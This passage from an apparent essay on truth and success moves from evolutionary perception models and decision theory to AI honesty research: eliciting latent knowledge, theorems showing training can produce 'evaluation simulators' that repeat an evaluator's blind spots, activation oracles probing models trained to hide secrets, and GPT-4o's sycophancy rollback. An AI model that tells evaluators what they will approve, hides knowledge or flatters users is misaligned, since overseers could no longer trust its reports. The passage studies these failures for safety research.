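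Seeing also used energy, in proportion to the information involved. It takes about 6.6 bits to distinguish 100 quantities, but only about 1.6 bits to distinguish three colours. When seeing used no energy, the truth agents did best. Against an interface agent, a truth agent earned 64.5 on average, another interface agent 61.8 and a critical realist 59.1. When seeing used up 10 per cent of what the truth agents earned, their average fell to 58.0, while the interface agents still earned 61.4. The interface agents overtook the truth agents when that share reached about 4 per cent. With 30 territories to inspect, the threshold was 2.8 per cent, and with 30 resources in each territory it was 0.5 per cent.

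The interface agents won this competition because their perception used less energy. Time mattered too. In an earlier and simpler game, Mark and colleagues let agents that saw only two colours choose first, because looking closely takes longer. They conclude only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction. They also list what the simulations leave out, including changing environments and creatures that learn.

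None of this supports the claim that a belief is true because it succeeds. As Harris's reply to Hoffman implies, the simulations only make sense if the amount of water in a patch is distinct from its payoff.

### Best guesses and whole probabilities

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues tried to replace the simulations with a general theorem. They compared two strategies for using the same sensory signals, "Truth" and "Fitness-only". A Truth organism works out which state of the world most probably produced each signal, then picks the signal whose most probable state has the highest payoff. A Fitness-only organism averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each signal, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the signal with the highest average.

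In their numerical example, a rare food is worth 20 and makes up a seventh of what is available. Two common foods, worth 4 and 3, make up three sevenths each. The organism has to choose between two stimuli, which we can think of as a sweet smell and a musty one. Behind the sweet smell, the probabilities of the foods worth 20, 4 and 3 are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Behind the musty smell they are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15. The average payoffs are therefore

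$$\text{sweet: } \frac{1\times 20 + 9\times 4 + 3\times 3}{13} = 5, \qquad \text{musty: } \frac{3\times 20 + 3\times 4 + 9\times 3}{15} = 6.6$$

The Truth organism compares only the most likely food behind each smell, which is worth 4 for the sweet smell and 3 for the musty one. It therefore always chooses the sweet smell and earns 5, while the Fitness-only organism chooses the musty smell and earns 6.6.

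According to the theorem, this is typical. If one draws the payoffs and the frequencies of the world's states at random from all the possible ones, and $|X|$ is the number of percepts an organism has, then Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least

$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

A Fitness-only organism by definition picks the territory with the highest average payoff, so a Truth organism can at best equal it, and does so only when both favour the same territory. Prakash and colleagues put the chance of that at $2/(|X|-1)$, where $|X|$ is the number of percepts. The chance that Fitness-only does better is therefore one half with 5 percepts and 98 per cent with 101.

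The count in their 2017 draft can't be quite right, since it gives a probability of 2 when there are two percepts. An easy fix is to use $1/|X|$, the probability that two unrelated choices among $|X|$ territories agree, which also shrinks as the number of percepts grows. But the two organisms' choices are related if similar states have similar payoffs, because the most likely state is then often a good guide to the average payoff. The organisms will therefore agree much more often than chance.

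A bigger problem with the theorem's name is that both organisms know the correct probability of every state behind every signal. The Fitness-only organism needs these probabilities to calculate its averages, and it differs from its rival only in that it doesn't rely on a single guess. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain may well take an umbrella, although dry weather is more likely, and this doesn't mean she prefers usefulness to truth. Prakash and colleagues proved that using a full set of accurate probabilities beats relying on a single best guess.

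They reply that they gave both organisms the same probabilities so that the two could compete on equal terms, and that the result discredits the idea that perception is inference about an objective world. In their view, the organism makes inferences among its own representations, which need not resemble anything outside it. They may be right, but a contest between two organisms that both have correct probabilities can't show how an organism without them would fare.

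### One pair of eyes and many goals

Suppose the forager in the small example has a second goal, fishing, and patches with more water hold more fish, so that patches with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of water have fishing payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If its colours follow quantity, green patches have an average payoff of 3.5 and red ones 1.5. It finds at least one green patch three times out of four, so its average payoff is 3. If its colours follow the old payoffs, red covers 1 and 4 units while green covers 2 and 3. Both colours then have an average payoff of 2.5, so the forager also averages 2.5.

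| What the forager can distinguish | Drinking (1, 5, 5, 1) | Fishing (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} from {3, 4} | 3 | 3 |
| {1, 4} from {2, 3} | 4 | 2.5 |
| All four quantities | 4 | 3.125 |

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues based their reply to Hoffman on this point. Their example is a frog whose eggs need moderately salty water and whose food lives in fresh water. If the frog's eyes only distinguish pools that are good for eggs from pools that are bad for eggs, fresh water and brine look the same, and the frog can't tell which pools have food.

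Adding one goal is not always enough to favour accurate perception. If the forager drinks and fishes equally often, the colours that follow the drinking payoffs still win, by 3.25 to 3. They lose only when the forager spends more than two thirds of its time fishing. Berke and colleagues found that accurate perception took over gradually as the number of payoff sets increased. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents that saw 11 quantities in two colours and made 100 choices per generation. They counted a population's dominant way of seeing as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken range, such as 1 to 6 red and 7 to 11 green. After 1,500 generations, accurate perception dominated in 8 per cent of simulations with one set of payoffs, 12 per cent with 5 sets, a majority with about 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

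The definition is generous, since an agent that sees only "6 or less" and "7 or more" knows very little about quantity. The payoffs also came from smooth curves, so neighbouring quantities usually had similar payoffs. If each goal's payoffs were assigned to quantities at random, grouping neighbours together would have no advantage over any other grouping of the same sizes. Real environments are probably closer to the smooth curves, because a slightly saltier pool is usually only slightly better or worse for eggs.

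The reply also assumes that perception stays the same when the goal changes. A frog that saw pools one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry could have a useful illusion for each goal. Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. They admit that psychologists still dispute how much goals can influence what people see, and present their argument as conditional on the answer. This assumption may not hold for language models, because changing the context of a conversation easily changes what a model appears to believe.

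Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, supplies the mathematics that the simulations lacked. He assumes that an agent has one fixed way of sorting states of the world into percepts, uses it for every task, and does well to the extent that a percept lets it estimate what the state is worth. For two states $w_1$ and $w_2$, the cost of lumping them together depends on

$$\sigma^2(w_1,w_2) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(w_1)-f(w_2))^2\big]$$

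where $f$ gives the value of each state for one task and the average runs over all the agent's tasks. If this number is zero, the agent loses nothing by confusing the two states. If it is greater than zero, an agent with enough percepts should keep them apart.

For a forager that only drinks, $\sigma^2$ is zero between 2 and 3 units and between 1 and 4, so two percepts are as good as four. Once it fishes half the time, every pair of quantities differs in value for at least one goal, and the best eyes would distinguish all four quantities. With only two colours, it has to confuse some of them. At that mix of goals, $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 between 2 and 3 and 4.5 between 1 and 4, but 8.5 between 1 and 2, which is why the inaccurate colours still work better.

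Dalla Riva calls the result "ecological veridicality". It covers both sides' findings. A creature with one task does best with an interface, while a creature with many tasks and fixed senses needs to see more of what is there. Even the second creature doesn't need to see nearly everything, because it can miss any distinction that affects none of its tasks without doing worse at them.

He also revives an objection that the psychologist Barton Anderson made in 2015. A creature that perceives only payoffs can tell that something is wrong but not how to fix it. If our forager settles on a red patch and can add or drain water, it can't tell from the color which to do, because red could mean too much water or too little.

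### Why free information doesn't hurt

The last row of the table, for a forager that distinguishes all four quantities, is never lower than the others. That is an instance of a theorem that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that if information is free, a rational agent never expects to do worse by getting it before deciding.

Suppose someone has to choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $s$. Write $P(s)$ for her probability for each state and $U(a,s)$ for how good the outcome would be. If she decides straight away, the best she can expect is

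$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

If she first makes an observation that could have various results $e$, she can choose a different action after each of them, and expects

$$V_{\text{look}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)$$

Let $a^*$ be the action she would choose without looking. She could always look and then do $a^*$ regardless. That would give her

$$\sum_e P(e)\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a^*,s) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a^*,s) = V_{\text{now}}$$

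because her probabilities after the various results average out to her probabilities beforehand. Choosing the best action after each result is at least as good as sticking to $a^*$, so $V_{\text{look}} \geq V_{\text{now}}$. She expects a gain whenever some possible result would make another action better than $a^*$.

For example, a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill. Treatment costs her 3, in money and side effects, and untreated illness costs 10. If she takes the treatment without a test, she loses 3. If she does nothing, she loses 10 with probability 0.2, or 2 on average, so doing nothing is better. A free and perfect test lets her take the treatment only if she needs it:

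$$0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$$

The test cuts her expected loss from 2 to 0.6. A less reliable test would still help. If it comes out positive for 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones, half of those who test positive are ill, so she should take the treatment if she tests positive, and her expected loss is 1.36. If the test is so poor that she would forgo treatment whatever the result, her expected loss stays at 2, so the test neither helps nor harms her.

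Good's theorem concerns what the patient expects given her own probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Harry was worse off for knowing when his flight left, because he caught it and died when it crashed. And if the patient badly misjudges how reliable the test is, she may act on its result when she shouldn't.

It also explains why accuracy did not help the forager. Good's theorem applies when comparing a forager that sees four quantities with one that sees two colours, because the first has strictly more information. But sorting by quantity gives different information from sorting by payoff, not more, so the theorem does not determine which a creature with room for only one should use.

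### When it is better not to know

The most common exception, even for someone who reasons perfectly, arises because information usually takes resources to get. The perfect test leaves the patient 1.4 better off on average, before counting what she gives up to take it, so she shouldn't take it if she gives up 1.5. Similarly, Mark and colleagues' truth agents did better than their rivals when seeing used no resources, as one would expect from Good's theorem, but lost when it used too many resources on detail they hardly needed.

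A belief can also affect someone directly, apart from the decisions it leads to. The film-goer who doesn't want to hear the ending loses the surprise as soon as she knows it. In the patient's case, suppose a positive result would cause her anxiety that costs her an extra $x$ on top of the treatment. Her expected loss with the test becomes

$$0.2\,(3+x) = 0.6 + 0.2x$$

which is more than 2 if $x$ is greater than 7. The stuck climber is another exception of this kind, since his confidence changes his chance of landing safely. Good's proof treats the value of an outcome as depending only on the action and the state of the world, and for these people it depends on the belief too.

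Knowledge can be less useful, or even harmful, when other people react to it. If an insurer adds 2 to the premium of anyone who has taken the test, the patient loses 2.6 on average if she takes it and 2 if she doesn't, even though the test is free and perfect. The knowledge would still help her if she could keep it secret. A card player who has seen an opponent's hand gains a great deal if nobody noticed, but very little if everybody did, because the others will refuse to bet against her.

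These exceptions are common in human life, but they don't give people a general reason to be inaccurate. The patient who avoids the test because of the insurer ends up with less information but no false belief. She still thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, which her evidence supports. The climber comes closest to having a motive for a false belief.

### What a robust agent must have learned

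Good's theorem implies that accurate information is worth having, but an agent might succeed without it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without an internal model of its surroundings. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to show in two papers that this approach has limits.

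Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. In the earlier sandbag example, an agent could predict floods quite well from sandbag sales until the government started giving sandbags away. An agent that copes with every change of this sort has to know that floods cause the sales and not the other way round. In this setting, one can prove Nozick's remark that the success of false beliefs is not robust.

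The proof works by finding the point at which an agent changes its mind. Imagine a doctor who is deciding whether to give a whole town a medicine. Drinking from a contaminated well causes a fever with some probability $p$, and nobody else gets it. As before, treatment costs 3 per person and an untreated fever costs 10. We tell her that officials have made a fraction $q$ of the town use the well, and ask what she would do. Not treating costs $10qp$ per person on average, so a doctor who always decides correctly will treat the town once

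$$10qp > 3$$

If she switches when $q$ reaches 0.5, then $p$ must be 0.6. We can work out this probability from her decisions, though she may never have put it into words. Richens and Everitt use such switching points to reconstruct the causes that affect an agent's payoff, without knowing how the agent was built or trained. Their method works only if the best decision depends on the circumstances. If it were right to treat every town whatever the well did, we could learn nothing about the well from her choices.

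Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as "reach the workshop, then repair the machine", or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, so $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short.

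Their proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on some unknown proportion of pushes. It must push the door 100 times, and we let it choose between the goal of having the door open at most $k$ times and the goal of having it open more than $k$ times. It must commit to one goal at the start by switching on a red or a blue lamp. A capable robot will choose whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If it chooses "more than $k$" for every $k$ up to 69 and "at most $k$" from 70 upwards, we can infer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. Repeating this for every state and action gives a table of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other one, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

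If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ the recovered one, they prove that

$$|\hat{P}-P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with an even chance and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.03 if it can handle 501. Long goals matter more than a high success rate. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of 5,001 steps has an error of at most about 0.03.

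The theorem's guarantee is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the agent that handles 501 steps could misjudge that probability by about 0.002, or twice its true value. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem's conditions, which is worrying if the event is something like an explosion.

Richens and colleagues prove separately that agents that care only about what happens next need no world model. Suppose a robot always presses the button most likely to turn on a light. We can infer from its choices that no other button works better, but no method could extract the probability that the button works, which might be 99 per cent or 1 per cent.

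They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a very small, randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the theorem's assumptions because, at every level of training, they failed completely at some goals. Encouragingly, the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

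### How much of a model this is

One might object that "contain" is too strong a word. You could draw a map of a city by asking a taxi driver for directions between every pair of streets, but that wouldn't show that she had ever had a map in her head. Richens and colleagues largely accept this. They claim that the agent's choices carry all the information in a world model, but expressly do not claim that the agent uses one for planning or knows anything in a deeper sense. The objection would have troubled Ramsey less than most philosophers, since he was willing to identify what a chicken believes by the conditions under which its behaviour succeeds.

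The procedure also recovers a fact about the environment, which the agent's success guarantees and which need not be the agent's own opinion. The researchers describe a variant that does recover opinions. It assumes that the agent acts consistently with its own picture of the world, rather than that it succeeds in the real one. The same questions then reveal that picture, whether or not it is accurate. A robot that wrongly thought the door opened half the time would switch at around 50. This variant has to assume from the start that the agent has such a picture.

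The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state of their environment and never choose at random, but people and robots see very little of theirs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses both restrictions, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies the same question for agents that must decide under uncertainty.

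An agent needs different knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Suppose a warning light and an alarm always come on together. The agent needs to know only that they do in order to predict and plan. If an electrician may disconnect the light, the agent also needs to know whether the alarm will still sound.

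### What the goals leave out

The results on Hoffman's foragers and DeepMind's agents conflict less than they seem to. A creature with one fixed payoff can do very well with perceptions that hide most of the truth, and an agent that cares only about the next step can act optimally without knowing any probabilities. Accuracy matters more as goals become longer and more varied, or as the environment becomes less predictable. The Hoffman group's simulations mostly cover simple cases, while the world-model theorems apply to more complicated ones.

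This gives some support to Kornblith's idea that true beliefs help people get whatever they want, but it also shows the idea's limits. Dalla Riva's measure is zero for any distinction that matters to none of an agent's tasks, and Richens and Everitt recover only the causes that affect the agent's payoff. So even a very capable agent can be completely wrong about something, such as the number of blades of grass in Central Park, without being less successful, provided that none of its goals depends on it.

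For an AI system whose only goal is approval, the people who rate it are part of the environment. To succeed across many questions, it has to predict accurately what they will like. It needs accurate beliefs about other matters, such as whether a medicine is safe, only to the extent that those facts affect the ratings.

These results also give an agent no more reason to share its accurate beliefs than the car dealer had. If an agent in the games that Mark and colleagues simulated chose second, saw exactly which territory was best and could talk, it would gain by telling its rival that that territory was worthless.

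## Training an AI to report what its developers cannot check

A capable AI system may have accurate beliefs but no reason to share them, so its developers have to give it one. When they can check what it says, they can reward it for true answers. It is much less clear what they should do when the system knows the answer and they don't.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, where "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. In the report's main example, a model predicts what cameras will show after various sequences of actions, and the developers choose the sequence whose predicted footage looks best. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show, so the developers need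 a way to make the model report it.

Models acquire such knowledge because it improves their performance on the tasks they are trained for, as we would expect from the world-model theorems. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an announcement of a talk by Christiano, Gerlach gives the example of a video model that predicts the next frame by working out how fast objects are moving. Training rewards the model for better predictions but not for reporting the speeds.

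The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which published the 2021 report, wanted honest answers only to "straightforward" questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. It offered prizes for solutions and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight people. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a proof that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee success.

### A weather reporter and an unmeasured fact

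Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers have the same readings, so they can check an answer about temperature. But no instrument records whether the sun was shining. If someone asks about that, the system can infer the answer from the readings, perhaps better than its developers can, but they have nothing to compare its answer with.

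A causal influence diagram represents this situation with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Arrows into the system's answer show what it can observe. With $Y$ for the sunshine, $M$ for the readings, $D$ for the answer and $U$ for the reward, the arrows are

$$Y \to M, \qquad M \to D, \qquad M \to U, \qquad D \to U$$

There is no arrow from $Y$ to $U$ because developers can calculate a reward only from what they observe. The sunshine can therefore affect the reward only through the readings.

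A new instrument can change the diagram. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope in September 1846, one degree from the position they had calculated. Friedl and colleagues treat the telescope as an extra arrow into Galle's decision. Developers could likewise buy a sunshine recorder, but they will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about. Observation isn't always enough either, since a drone's operator may receive all the data from its laser sensor and still be unable to tell what shape the obstacle is.

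To define truthfulness and honesty, Friedl and colleagues use one model of the world as it is and another of the world as the system takes it to be. A truthful answer gives the actual value of the variable. An honest answer gives the value that the system considers most probable. If $o$ stands for what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ for probabilities in its own model of the world, then

$$D \text{ is truthful} \iff D = Y$$

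$$D \text{ is honest} \iff \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=D \mid o) \geq \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \text{ for every value } y$$

This standard of honesty is slightly weaker than the one Evans and colleagues set. Suppose the system thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it was sunny, 35 per cent that it was overcast and 25 per cent that it was foggy. "It was sunny" then counts as honest, although the system thinks it is probably false. Friedl and colleagues chose a definition based on best guesses partly because language models usually make plain assertions instead of listing probabilities.

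### When an honest answer is also a true one

Developers usually can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can try rewarding truth. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call by the football referee who trusts his linesmen, and he earns a bonus for each correct call. His best strategy is to be honest and make whichever call he thinks is most likely to be right, though he will occasionally lose a bonus because the linesmen misled him.

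Theorem 4.1 adds that if a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. "Enough information" means that what the system observes leaves only one possible answer, $y^*$. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a system that capable must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. If its probabilities are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y^* \mid o) \geq 1-\varepsilon$$

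If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the system assigns the true answer a higher probability than all the other answers combined, so its best guess is right.

The information requirement is so demanding that a referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time doesn't meet it. Even where honest answers would always be true, training won't necessarily produce a system that gives them.

### Two goals that fit one training record

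Friedl and colleagues' other main example is an AI that checks computer code. Suppose an engineer labels 100 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the system earns a point whenever its answer matches her label. An honest system says whether it believes the code works, while an evaluation simulator says whatever it expects the engineer to conclude. The 2021 report called these systems the "direct translator" and the "human simulator", according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). Friedl and colleagues renamed the second because the evaluator need not be a person.

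If the engineer labels everything correctly and both systems are good at their tasks, the systems give the same 100 answers. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that such training gives an AI no reason to tell the truth rather than say what its questioner thinks is true.

Lemma 1 generalises this. Suppose two goals require the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere. If training may produce any system that performs perfectly in training, it may produce one with the wrong goal, and we couldn't detect this from the training record.

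Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation. The system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. If code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, a simulator may find the flaw, predict that she would miss it, and report that the code is fine.

### Predictable mistakes and random ones

Now suppose the engineer mislabels 5 of the 100 pieces of code, while both systems always detect whether the code works. Their scores depend on whether her mistakes follow a pattern.

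| The engineer's labels | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 correct | 100 | 100 |
| 5 wrong, in a predictable way | 95 | 100 |
| 5 wrong, at random | 95 | 95 |

Perhaps she always overlooks a certain mistake in loops, and five pieces contain it. The simulator learns this, calls those five pieces correct and scores 100, while the honest system calls them faulty and scores 95. If she instead makes five random slips because she is tired, the simulator can't predict where they will be. Its best guess about each label is still the truth, so it gives the same answers as the honest system.

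According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the highest possible expected reward is an evaluation simulator. A mistake can be learnable without happening every time. If the engineer overlooks the loop mistake with probability $q$, the expected reward for each piece of code that contains it is

$$\text{answering "faulty": } 1-q, \qquad \text{answering "correct": } q$$

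The false answer therefore has a higher expected reward when $q$ is above one half. If she overlooks the mistake only 40 per cent of the time, the honest answer still has the higher expected reward.

When the mistakes are predictable, the honest system looks worse to its developers. The five points it loses come from the five labels the engineer got wrong, so she could learn from rechecking them. But if the developers treat her labels as correct, they will train the system to repeat her mistakes.

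We can call the simulator dishonest, rather than mistaken, only if we can show that it knows its answer is false. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem to show this, but the theorem covers only facts that affect the system's reward. If a flaw never affected any label, a system might earn the maximum reward without learning to recognise the flaw, and its false answer would then be an honest mistake.

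### A perfect record that settles nothing

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If training does not favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

Suppose the developers use the system on 100 new pieces of code, 10 of which have flaws that the engineer would miss. The honest system is right about all 100, and the simulator is right about 90. But if the engineer checks their answers, she will mark all 100 of the simulator's answers correct and only 90 of the honest system's.

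Collecting more correct labels of the same kind doesn't help, since both systems would match those too. The developers need labels for questions that the engineer would get wrong. They could use old programs whose flaws were found years later, since these labels would expose a system that only predicts her first impression. But the new labels would also fit a system that predicts what engineers conclude after a few years, and some flaws take longer to find.

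*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, and later asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. A model that has learned how better oversight changes the right answer might extend that pattern to the ideal case. But if no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, a model that extends the pattern differently would also fit the training data.

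Economists know how to reward honesty in some situations. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer hands over the object. A chatbot usually gets no reward for its answer to a customer, so its training has to leave it disposed to be honest after the rewards stop.

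### What the theorems assume

Indifference is the assumption that, for all the developers know, training may produce any of the equally capable systems. Theorem 5.2 follows quickly from this assumption, because the simulator gets a perfect score, so training may produce it. The paper's abstract omits the assumption and says that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, which is more than the theorem proves.

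Real training starts from a particular model and probably reaches some solutions more easily than others. For a language model, reporting what it represents as true may be easier to learn than one engineer's blind spots. But the model was first trained to predict what people write, which may make simulating people easier. The theorem shows that a perfect training score doesn't rule out a simulator, but it gives no probability that training will produce one, so experiments would be needed to find out which tendency is stronger.

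Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the AI system divide the world into the same variables. A modern doctor asked how much black bile a patient has can't honestly name an amount, because nothing in her understanding of the body corresponds to the question. ARC considers translating between two such different models of the world to be the core difficulty of ELK. The impossibility result is, if anything, more worrying because it holds even when the problem is made easier by leaving this difficulty out.

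### Feedback from inside the model

An honest system and a simulator that give identical answers in training must still differ internally, because they would behave differently in other situations. Developers who could detect that difference could reward the honest system over the simulator, which they cannot do from the training answers alone.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal information missing from its answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple probes of the models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, could usually still recover the right answer.

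In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed a more flexible method. They trained a copy of a language model, the oracle, to answer ordinary questions about the original model's activations. They recorded activations while the original model read a text, then added them to the oracle's own activations at marked places in a question. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the model, yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and tasks that involved predicting nearby words.

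Researchers tested oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another adapted its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knew the gender, which is close to the situation in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The oracle identified the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier technique that looks inside a model. On a task involving secret coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. On one of the three tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

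Karvonen and colleagues warn that activation oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when pressed for them. In many apparent successes, the oracles had only reconstructed nearby text and answered from that.

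In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the oracles' training and raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still frequently make things up. On the secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent when the researchers asked ten times and accepted only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold.

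They also found that some earlier results were too pessimistic. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time, because it tended to answer "no" regardless. But it leaned less strongly towards "no" when the model was sycophantic. Ranking the cases by how weakly it leaned towards "no" placed a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

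Another difficulty is that the oracle starts as a copy of the model, so it may already have the fault developers are looking for. In the LessWrong post *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, researchers trained oracles from models that already had an unusual habit, and the oracles rarely identified it.

Karvonen and colleagues used oracles to examine models, not to reward them. If developers rewarded a system based on an oracle's answers, the system could earn reward by being honest or by developing activations that the oracle misreads as honest. The oracle itself may also have learned to detect what people call true, rather than what is true, if people decided which statements in its training counted as true.

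### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed changing what the system is trained to learn. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it, and its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Before training, a program would rewrite most sources as records of who said what, so "This code is correct" would become "the engineer said that this code is correct". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as plain facts. The system would then have to explain why the engineer said this, and it must always consider the explanation that the code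 is correct. It would learn to give each explanation a probability based on all the evidence.

Developers could then ask separately whether the code is correct and whether the engineer would say so. An evaluation simulator treats every question as one about what the engineer would say. The proposal encourages the system to distinguish the two questions, because facts often provide simpler explanations of what people say. If a hundred programmers say that a program crashes, the hypothesis that it crashes explains all their reports.

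This argument is weaker when people share a mistake. If a hundred programmers say a program is safe, it may be safe, or they may all have overlooked the same flaw. Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong interpretation to conflict with other evidence, which here might include a record of crashes. But they acknowledge that they are assuming facts will usually provide the better explanation, and that researchers still need to test this.

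They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Take any group of predictors with about the same training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of any such group that is dangerous before training, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous ($R$) and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common ($C$), the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ should be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Both arguments are theoretical and don't rest on measurements of a working system.

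The 2026 Scientist AI paper doesn't give a finished algorithm for rewriting the sources, and acknowledges that "ELK is not fully resolved". Beliefs that the system can't put into words might still influence its answers. Friedl and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, say that their results apply to systems of this kind. Having no goals is therefore not enough to escape Theorem 5.2. The training would also have to favour facts over what people say about them.

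### What a reward can refer to

The diagrams support step 3 of the argument about honest AI, which says that success in training is whatever the reward measures. A reward can depend on an evaluator's verdict, but not directly on a fact that the evaluator can't observe. Theorem 5.1 also provides a way to reach step 4 without step 1. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, training for honesty rewards a system for repeating them, whichever theory of truth is correct.

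But an instrumentalist who identifies truth with the evaluator's verdict can't say what has gone wrong. Write $E$ for the engineer's verdict on a piece of code and $Y$ for whether the code is correct. If being correct just meant getting her approval, then

$$Y = E$$

by definition. She could never mislabel anything, so the five mistakes in the example would be impossible. The honest system's best guess about the code would also be its best guess about her verdict, which is exactly what the simulator reports. There would be no difference between the two systems, although the faulty loop would still crash the program.

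If the engineer were infallible, $Y$ and $E$ would also always match, but they would remain different things, like the books on Russell's library shelves and the entries in a perfect catalogue. We could still ask what would happen if she made a mistake.

The honest system and the simulator differ as long as truth is more than this engineer's verdict, so the argument doesn't require the correspondence view of truth. Most of the pragmatists would agree that truth is more than the verdict. Peirce and James would both appeal to what happens afterward, such as further inquiry or a crash, and developers can't include those events in the reward until they have happened.

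## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on approval

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It had trained the updated model partly on users' approval, and began withdrawing the update the following Monday because the model had become sycophantic.

OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On 2 May it described the training and testing in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

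### A thumbs-up as a reward

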